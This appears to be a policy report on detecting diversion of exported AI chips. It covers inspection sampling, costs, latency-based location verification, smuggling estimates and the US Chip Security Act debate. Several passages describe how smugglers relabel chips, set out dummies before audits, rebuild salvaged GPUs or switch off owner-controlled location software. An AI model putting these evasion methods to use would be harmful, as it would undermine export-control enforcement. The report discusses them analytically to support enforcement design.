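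Inspectors should also report unreadable chips separately, so that officials can see whether one customer has far more of them than others. Counting them as passes would let anyone hide a substitute by making sure it doesn't respond, while counting them as fraud would wrongly accuse owners whose chips have ordinary hardware faults.

Inspectors can't tell from one confirmed missing chip roughly how many are missing overall. If exactly one chip in a sample of 230 is missing, the best estimate for a stock of 1 million is about 4,300 missing chips, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 110 to 24,000, so the owner may have lost a single chip or diverted a whole warehouse. Inspectors would learn more by checking that owner's other chips than by continuing to sample the whole registry.

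### Cost and inspection capacity

CNAS estimated that its program would cost about $10.92 million a year, almost all of it in fixed costs:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 33 staff, three in a central office and one in each of 30 field offices | $9.9 million |
| Spare chips to lend to owners | $0.8 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| 500 inspections at $200 each | $0.1 million |

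Inspections are such a small part of the total cost that doing many more would add little. At the same prices, the total would be about $12.7 million with 9,300 inspections a year. CNAS allowed under ten minutes of staff time per chip, or about 1,550 hours for 9,300 chips, which is less than a year's work for one person. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing inspections could cost less than $1 million.

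The estimate has no separate item for investigating chips that fail inspection, which could be the most expensive part. If each of the 93 false alarms from 9,300 inspections led to a site visit, the number of visits would equal about a tenth of the post-shipment verifications BIS did in 2021. CNAS acknowledged that there would be other costs. As a rough check, it looked at another BIS program that cost $37.6 million for 114 posts. At that rate, 33 posts would cost about the same as the estimate's total.

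Owners would bear some of the burden too. CNAS expected data centers to replace about 5 percent of their GPUs a year anyway, or 100 in every 2,000, so removing one more for inspection would add little work. At the 0.45 percent rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, they would replace only nine, and one extra removal would increase the work by about 11 percent. That is still modest, although removing a working GPU interrupts a customer's job, unlike replacing a dead one.

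BIS's current capacity is small by comparison. CNAS reported that BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, about 900 of them post-shipment verifications. The 460 inspections in CNAS's example would equal about half the number of those verifications, and 9,300 would be about ten times that number. This comparison is rough because one visit can cover many chips, but BIS also has to check many other kinds of exports.

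In June 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that officers performed post-shipment verifications on less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). A small sample can be enough if officials choose it at random from a complete list and the check reliably detects substitutes. CNAS's plan, for example, would inspect only 0.05 percent of registered chips a year.

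BIS has grown slowly. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but say even this would not close its resource gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the exporter would have a conflict of interest, like the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case.

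Starting in a few countries would make the program more manageable. Avellar and Grunewald suggest places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* listed five higher-risk countries, these three plus Indonesia and Brazil, and required licenses for advanced chips going there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. Those reports and the license applications could supply the first entries in a registry, but inspectors would still need equipment that could read the chips and a secure place to receive them.

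## What authentication cannot show about location, ownership and use

A genuine chip that matches its registry entry can still be part of an export violation. Export rules restrict where an AI chip may go, who may have it and, increasingly, who may use it over the internet.

### Genuine chips shipped onward

Diverted chips usually travel through a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS described shell companies and distributors that import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, after which the shell companies disappear. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. An inspector who visits before the chips leave will find the expected hardware at the expected location.

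OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes 72 servers that customs officers stopped in June. The shipper had declared them as computer components, and they were bound for another Asian country. Authenticating the servers would have shown that they contained controlled chips, but not that they were about to leave the country.

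A check at delivery also cannot show what happens to the chips afterward. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a news report about a broker called William, whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts 2,400 chips that William handled among those allegedly diverted.

Detecting that chips have been shipped onward requires later evidence about the same units, such as a second visit, a return request or a location check. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. They rate this method as low in effectiveness on its own because smugglers can forge documents.

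Counting chips can sometimes reveal that some are missing when authentication can't. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Even if all of those passed an authenticity check, the check wouldn't account for the other 50,000 or so. The gap doesn't prove that the missing GPUs went to China, but it gives investigators a specific discrepancy to ask about.

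### Salvaged chips on rebuilt boards

Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, found Chinese repair shops that remove working GPUs from dead circuit boards and rebuild the cards by hand, sometimes with more memory than any version Nvidia sells. The reporters also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies, in violation of US export law.

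A GPU stripped from its card leaves behind the serial numbers on the card and case. Any built-in key stays with the GPU, so the GPU would still sign a valid attestation on its new board. In a data-center accelerator, the memory is inside the same package as the processor, which would make adding memory much harder, but a skilled shop might still be able to move the whole package to another board.

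Under the US defense definition, a rebuilt card is counterfeit only if the seller knowingly passes it off as unmodified. A card that a shop openly sells as rebuilt is therefore not counterfeit, even if the GPU on it reached China illegally.

To detect that a GPU has been moved to another board, an inspector would need evidence about the board as well as the chip. A signed parts list that pairs the GPU with its original board would reveal the move if the board has its own identity. Otherwise the inspector would have to examine the solder and the memory chips. Disposal records could help too. If a registry lists a GPU as scrapped and the GPU later responds to an authentication challenge, somebody has put it back into use.

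### Front companies

A registry can name a chip's owner without showing who controls that owner. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined the ownership of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, because journalists had identified it as the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This finding is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation, and no mark or key on the GPUs could show whether one occurred.

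Small purchases can be just as hard to detect. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips through companies without credentials, as small items in multimillion-dollar contracts.

The further evidence needed here is mostly corporate paperwork. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to collect the buyer's ownership structure, major shareholders, directors, intended use and facility addresses, then compare the names with government lists of restricted parties. The exporter or an auditor would also check whether the purchase fits the buyer's business. Commercial screening services can automate much of this, but they will miss hidden owners who aren't in their data. Screening also happens before export, so it won't detect later changes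 in the buyer's ownership.

Sellers have limited legal reason to keep checking what happens to chips after a sale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for a reseller's actions unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. But they must follow up on warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the truth.

### Remote use by a restricted customer

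A customer can also use a chip without possessing it. Fortune (2025) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and take the models home. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had previously rented servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the Malaysian firm later asked it to register a local company.

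The hardware could pass every check in a case like this, because the GPUs are genuine, nobody has opened the servers, and both the location and the owner match the record. The arrangement may have been legal. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that US rules generally let Chinese customers use chips outside China, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. The Commerce Department has since issued rules on remote access.

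The evidence needed to enforce such rules is in the cloud provider's records. An auditor would have to establish who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing it received. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the last of these:

computation = peak speed × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each GPU can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer uses 40 percent of that capacity. The total is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000, or about 10²⁴ operations. The auditor can compare this total with the hours on the customer's bill.

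A customer could stay under a limit by splitting the work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald think providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The total also shows how much work the chips did but not its purpose. Some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need an unusually large amount of computing.

### How much hardware is diverted

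*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, had seen 32 restricted chips on the network of a Chinese state-owned company. Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reported that Lava found them through monitoring systems linked to the network. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor, according to the Tom's Hardware article.

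Thirty-two chips are little evidence of the total smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Nvidia's description may therefore be fair for its worldwide business, but if the estimate is even roughly right, smuggling supplies a large share of China's capacity, which the export controls are meant to limit.

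Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. One started with indictments and news investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI lowered that number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, although both relied on some of the same news reports.

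The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of it had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of 3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, or 375,000 at 80 percent. The report gives the top of its plausible range for the detection rate as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for almost 90 percent of the known total.

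Other evidence points in the same direction:

- **Trade statistics.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, though countries may also classify or time the same shipment differently.
- **Individual shipments.** C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so the true figure is almost certainly higher.
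- **Online listings.** CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

### Measuring distance by response time

Location verification provides technical evidence of where a chip is. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because the signals often can't get through data-center walls and can be forged, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is to time the chip's replies to landmark servers, whose locations are known.

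A landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Because a signal takes time to travel, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the calculation as

D = T × 200,

where D is the maximum distance in kilometers and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, T is 5, and the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away.

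Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in southern Malaysia. A 10-millisecond reply over fiber means the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because parts of Indonesia are also within 1,000 km. A 30-millisecond reply would allow a distance of up to 3,000 km and couldn't rule out southern China.

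The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, and network equipment and the chip's own processing add time. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). If two landmarks 1,600 km apart each receive a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of both. It therefore lies in the overlap of two circles of that radius, one centred on each landmark. The overlap is 400 km wide and 1,200 km long, and covers about a tenth of either circle. A third landmark in another direction could reduce it further.

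An unsigned technical note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to make the measurements more reliable. Each landmark would time about 20 replies and keep the shortest time, since congestion only makes replies slower. Landmarks would also time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in that region. Officials would look for a consistent pattern over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious. The note cites a European experiment that was accurate to within 100 km using 80 landmarks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centers in the same city.

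Checking a chip's location by response time involves a tradeoff between precision and security. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that attackers can add delay but cannot remove it. This is true if the distance limit is based on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, but not if it is calibrated to ordinary internet traffic. IAPS warns that a private network can be faster than the public internet and make a chip seem closer than it is. Using the vacuum speed of 300 km per millisecond would prevent this, but would widen the 1,000 km circle to 1,500 km. IAPS's experiments with real response times suggested that chips at their declared location might then fail to prove it more than half the time.

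### Why the chip needs its own identity

A fast reply shows only that something nearby answered. The signature connects the reply to a particular GPU.

The timer also helps expose relayed answers, which ordinary attestation can't detect. A computer in Malaysia could still forward the challenge to a GPU in China, but it would have to wait for the signed reply, and the extra distance would lengthen the delay.

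A location check that relies on a stored key fails if someone copies the key, because a computer near the landmark could then answer immediately while the GPU ran in another country. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by their hardware fingerprints instead. The prototype recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but these don't show that the method would work worldwide, where it would have to distinguish millions of GPUs.

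According to the unsigned note, most AI accelerators cannot carry out the exchange themselves and need the server's central processor to handle the messages. The processor should only pass on what the GPU has signed, without being able to copy the GPU's credentials.

Like attestation, location checks need a chip that is running. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these checks therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. But if a chip starts reporting and then stops for a long time, officials have a reason to ask where it is.

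### Demonstrations and Nvidia's software

Researchers have demonstrated a basic location check on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used landmark servers from Google's cloud service, which suggests that a verification program could rent existing servers. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, quotes Nvidia as saying that a software version is "technically feasible to develop."

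The cost appears small compared with the value of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The yearly range corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for customers. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether GPUs are at their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

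Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The announcement also applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a shell company that bought servers for supposed internal use and never switched them on. Nvidia said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

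### Insiders who can corrupt the record

All of these checks depend on chips being enrolled honestly. An employee of the chip maker or server builder with enough access could record the wrong customer, leave a chip out of the registry or certify a key that belongs to no real chip. Inspectors would later compare the hardware with these false records and might find nothing wrong. The seniority of the accused in the Super Micro case shows why a check shouldn't rely on one company's staff, although the allegations don't involve forged keys.

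In response to the wider risk, Nvidia's board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and in November 2026 the company announced a new chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board. This could make it easier to report a senior manager. But Super Micro's own review of its exports showed that board oversight does not guarantee compliance.

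Outside evidence is harder for one insider to control. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors compare the exporter's records with those of carriers, warehouses and the final site. An insider who changed only the exporter's entry would create a mismatch. Tracking chips from fabrication onward, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, would add records from before the server builder received the chips. Neither safeguard would detect a false entry that every company in the chain had agreed on.

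Location checks need similar independence. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers would both put the keys in the chips and run the landmark servers, so a well-placed insider might be able to corrupt both the identity and the measurement. The unsigned note proposes spreading landmarks across several cloud providers and combining their readings with a method that tolerates a limited number of false readings. This would protect the distance estimate from a few compromised servers, but every server would still accept a key that the manufacturer had wrongly certified.

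## Export-control law and the dispute over required chip checks

US export rules control AI chips mainly through licenses. An exporter asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for permission, names the recipient and certifies that it will meet certain conditions. BIS issued two important rules on AI chips in 2026, and both rely on licenses and customer checks, not on evidence from the chip after export. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders plan to pass as part of the annual defense bill, would add a requirement to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. The chip industry has fought the act since 2025.

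### Testing chips bound for China

The first rule took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licenses to send advanced AI chips to China and Macau. It now considers applications case by case if the chip falls below set performance thresholds, as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X do. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) lists what the exporter must certify. For example, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, and the recipient must have strict procedures for checking its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product to verify its performance.

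The test checks whether the chip is as slow as the exporter says. It could expose a more powerful chip relabelled as an H200, if the laboratory tests the units in the shipment and not a sample the exporter picked. It can't distinguish one H200 from another, because they all have the same specifications. A laboratory with a running chip could also read its unique identifier, but the conditions that Yang and Shah list don't require that. The condition headed "No Diversion" concerns factory capacity, and requires that making chips for China not take production away from US customers.

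The rule may not be getting much use. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses.

### Licenses for five more countries

The second rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Prosecutors in the Los Angeles smuggling case said that shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore had needed no license at the time. Such shipments would need one now, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in the United States and the exporter filed the required reports.

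The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a country. A Malaysian distributor that sells a server to another Malaysian company may therefore need a US license, which lets BIS see some resales that the original exporter never sees. BIS can add countries to the list and says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

The rule also covers remote use. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the embargoed countries include China. A data center also needs a license if it later takes on such a customer, and it has 90 days to get a license if it already had such customers.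 Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

These are legal duties to ask permission and to investigate customers and their owners. They give an officer a named recipient to check and make more kinds of undeclared resale illegal. But someone willing to falsify a data-center lease can also falsify a license application. BIS is accepting comments on the rule for 60 days, so the details could change.

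### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes and criticizes the bill's main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, while disclaiming any legal expertise.

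The committee's text applies to "covered integrated circuit products", broadly the advanced chips that already need export licenses. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any such product sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must let people reliably verify whether the product has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at the time.

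The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, and the text gives about four examples, any one of which could be enough. Two are location verification and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* mentions certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, calls this kind of option a "legal attestation", meaning a company's signed promise rather than the cryptographic statement that a GPU produces. Commerce would choose among the options.

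This is looser than before. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". Six days before the committee vote, the sponsors still described their bill as requiring location verification. The committee's text would let Commerce settle for audits. The deadlines have also moved, by Rehman's account:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
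|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Enhanced mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require them if appropriate | Commerce "may" require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

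If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027. The enhanced ones, if Commerce required them at all, could arrive as late as the end of 2030. Commerce could move faster than these outer limits.

Companies would have to report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This includes cases with evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, such as efforts to disable or spoof the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report. That closes a loophole, but spare servers in storage don't respond either, so BIS might receive many reports about hardware that nobody has moved.

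Another provision would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip, in effect a chip registry. Rehman objects that keeping the record would be optional.

The best-known clause concerns kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. In the version that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes, the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, back doors and spyware, but that overstates the clause. The clause limits what Commerce can demand but doesn't stop a manufacturer from building a kill switch voluntarily. It also doesn't mention back doors, which could give someone secret access without affecting performance.

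### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the official action line reproduced in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the same count, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. House committees sometimes take a voice vote first and a recorded one later, which might explain the difference.

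The full House has not voted on the bill separately. Its supporters turned instead to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators would include the Chip Security Act in a package of amendments to their version, along with two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

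The defense bill moved slowly. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the start of debate, partly over the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a version passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee.

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and that Congress could release the final defense bill within days. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, though negotiators may have changed the committee's text.

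### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that existing checks have failed. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), Cotton and Huizenga listed seven examples of smuggling or official warnings about it, as well as the Super Micro indictment. They quoted Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS and feared that the smuggling the agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". They conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but asked Commerce to start requiring technical safeguards without waiting for the law.

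Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote.

Supporters argue that verification would let the United States sell more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reasons that officials who can't track individual chips must either tolerate smuggling or restrict exports to whole regions, and that such restrictions push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. The November rule fits this description, since it subjects honest Malaysian buyers to a license requirement because others have smuggled chips through Malaysia. The bill as introduced, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's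 *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), also suggested that chip security could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partners.

However, the provisions that Rehman quotes do not require Commerce to relax any control in return. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), CBO expects the bill to increase the number of licenses BIS denies. Whether exports become easier, as promised, depends on what officials do after the mechanisms are working.

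### Nvidia and the fear of back doors

In August 2025, Nvidia opposed suggestions that exported chips should have kill switches. The company said such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it said. This is a serious concern for hardware sold by the million, because a flaw in a control built into every chip would expose every owner at once.

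Supporters reply that location verification needs no hidden access. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a software update that only measures how long a signal takes to travel. The update would run under the owner's control, separately from other computing work, and couldn't slow the chip or read its data. The Fund contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s that let officials decrypt private messages. It also quotes Nvidia's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

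That answers the objection for signal timing, but not for every enhanced mechanism that Commerce might require. It also creates a problem for supporters, because if the owner controls the software, a smuggler who owns the chip can turn it off. The smuggler still can't forge the signed reply without the key, but can stop the chip from sending it. Making the mechanism more harmless to honest owners therefore makes the scheme more dependent on investigators following up on chips that stop replying.

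Privacy raises a similar problem. The Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The committee's text seems to go further, because it requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed in place and allows Commerce to record where every exported chip is.

Nvidia's position has become less clear. Newsroom America summarized a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. That month, Nvidia also announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that Nvidia is forming a national security and global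 intelligence team.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Senator Jim Banks also accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against "my bill". According to Faisal, that bill was the Gain AI Act, so the exchange is not evidence that Nvidia lobbied on the Chip Security Act.

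### Untested, costly and bad for trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposes the bill on broader grounds. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The SIA argues that rushing out complex, costly features could reduce foreign customers' trust in American chips and weaken the country's lead in AI. It says its members already work with law enforcement against diversion.

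SIA issued the statement on March 3, more than three weeks before the committee approved its version of the bill. SIA's complaint about on-chip mechanisms is weaker against that version, because Commerce could satisfy the bill's requirement with audits. The complaint could become stronger again if Commerce later required enhanced mechanisms.

The two sides disagree about how much testing location verification needs before it is mandated. Trade groups want it "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because companies that refuse to deploy the technology can then cite the lack of deployment. It points to prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Research prototypes don't show how often the method would wrongly flag chips if used on millions of them, so SIA's worry is reasonable. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which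 should produce useful evidence about error rates if Nvidia publishes it. But data from cooperative customers would be of little use in judging how the method works on owners who are trying to cheat.

SIA gives no figure for the cost. CBO estimates a cost of $12 million over six years, which would pay for ten BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. CBO also expects the bill's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. That estimate leaves out what exporters of advanced chips would spend on the mechanisms, because they already need a license and US law doesn't count new license conditions as mandates. It covers only companies that have to supply information to the government but don't need a license, so supporters can't use it to show that chip security would be cheap for industry. Other estimates put location software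 and its servers at a few million dollars a year, which would be trivial for Nvidia, but hardware changes would cost more.

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, has also warned that tracking requirements could make US companies less competitive. The objection that a mandate would reduce customers' trust is the hardest to weigh because nobody has measured how many customers it would put off. Buyers who already accept Nvidia's monitoring of temperature and power might accept one more measurement, but those who fear the US government more than Nvidia might not, since the new measurement exists to serve that government.

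### The view from China

China's objections are partly about trade. In July, Beijing criticized the plan to put all three chip bills in the defense bill, objecting to the proposed sales ban and the equipment controls as well as chip tracking (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Chinese regulators also suspect that American chips could track their users. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The strongest argument for this suspicion is that buyers cannot confirm what closed firmware does, and American politicians have openly asked for chips that report on their owners. Nvidia's assurances don't resolve this concern, because a law could change what the company must install.

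The kill-switch clause would reassure a foreign buyer that the bill doesn't compel Nvidia to make chips that Washington can turn off. But it doesn't protect the buyer against a different law, or against location reporting, which is the bill's purpose. Publishing the software for outside experts to examine would help more than the clause does.

China's government also has an interest in opposing any tool that finds smuggled chips, because Chinese companies allegedly buy them. Chinese suspicion alone is a weak reason not to track chips that aren't supposed to be in China, but it matters more for legal sales. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, although the company has told investors to expect no revenue there. Buyers in friendly countries, the customers SIA worries about losing, could share China's doubts about closed firmware.

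### Could marks or inspections satisfy the bill?

The definition of a chip security mechanism has included "a physical security mechanism" since 2025. A tamper-evident seal or an engraved code might fit that phrase, but the mechanism must also allow reliable verification of illegal diversion. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A physical tag can't show which country a chip is in unless someone goes to the site and reads the tag.

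Audits are a better fit for the bill because the committee's text names them. An auditor could establish which of the recorded chips are present by reading each unit's mark or by having running GPUs sign a fresh challenge. Recent Nvidia GPUs can already sign such challenges, so the signature check would need no new circuit and create no new back door. Audits are also practical for air-gapped data centers, which can't respond to a distant server because they have no outside network connection.

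Rehman's main criticism is that the audits need only be "periodic". In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly had time to set out dummies before each visit, and a predictable schedule would give others the same chance. The wording lets Commerce make visits random or short-notice but doesn't require it. With only one audit a year, a diverted chip would also be gone for six months on average before anyone looked, assuming diversions were spread evenly over the year. The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent at least $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks.

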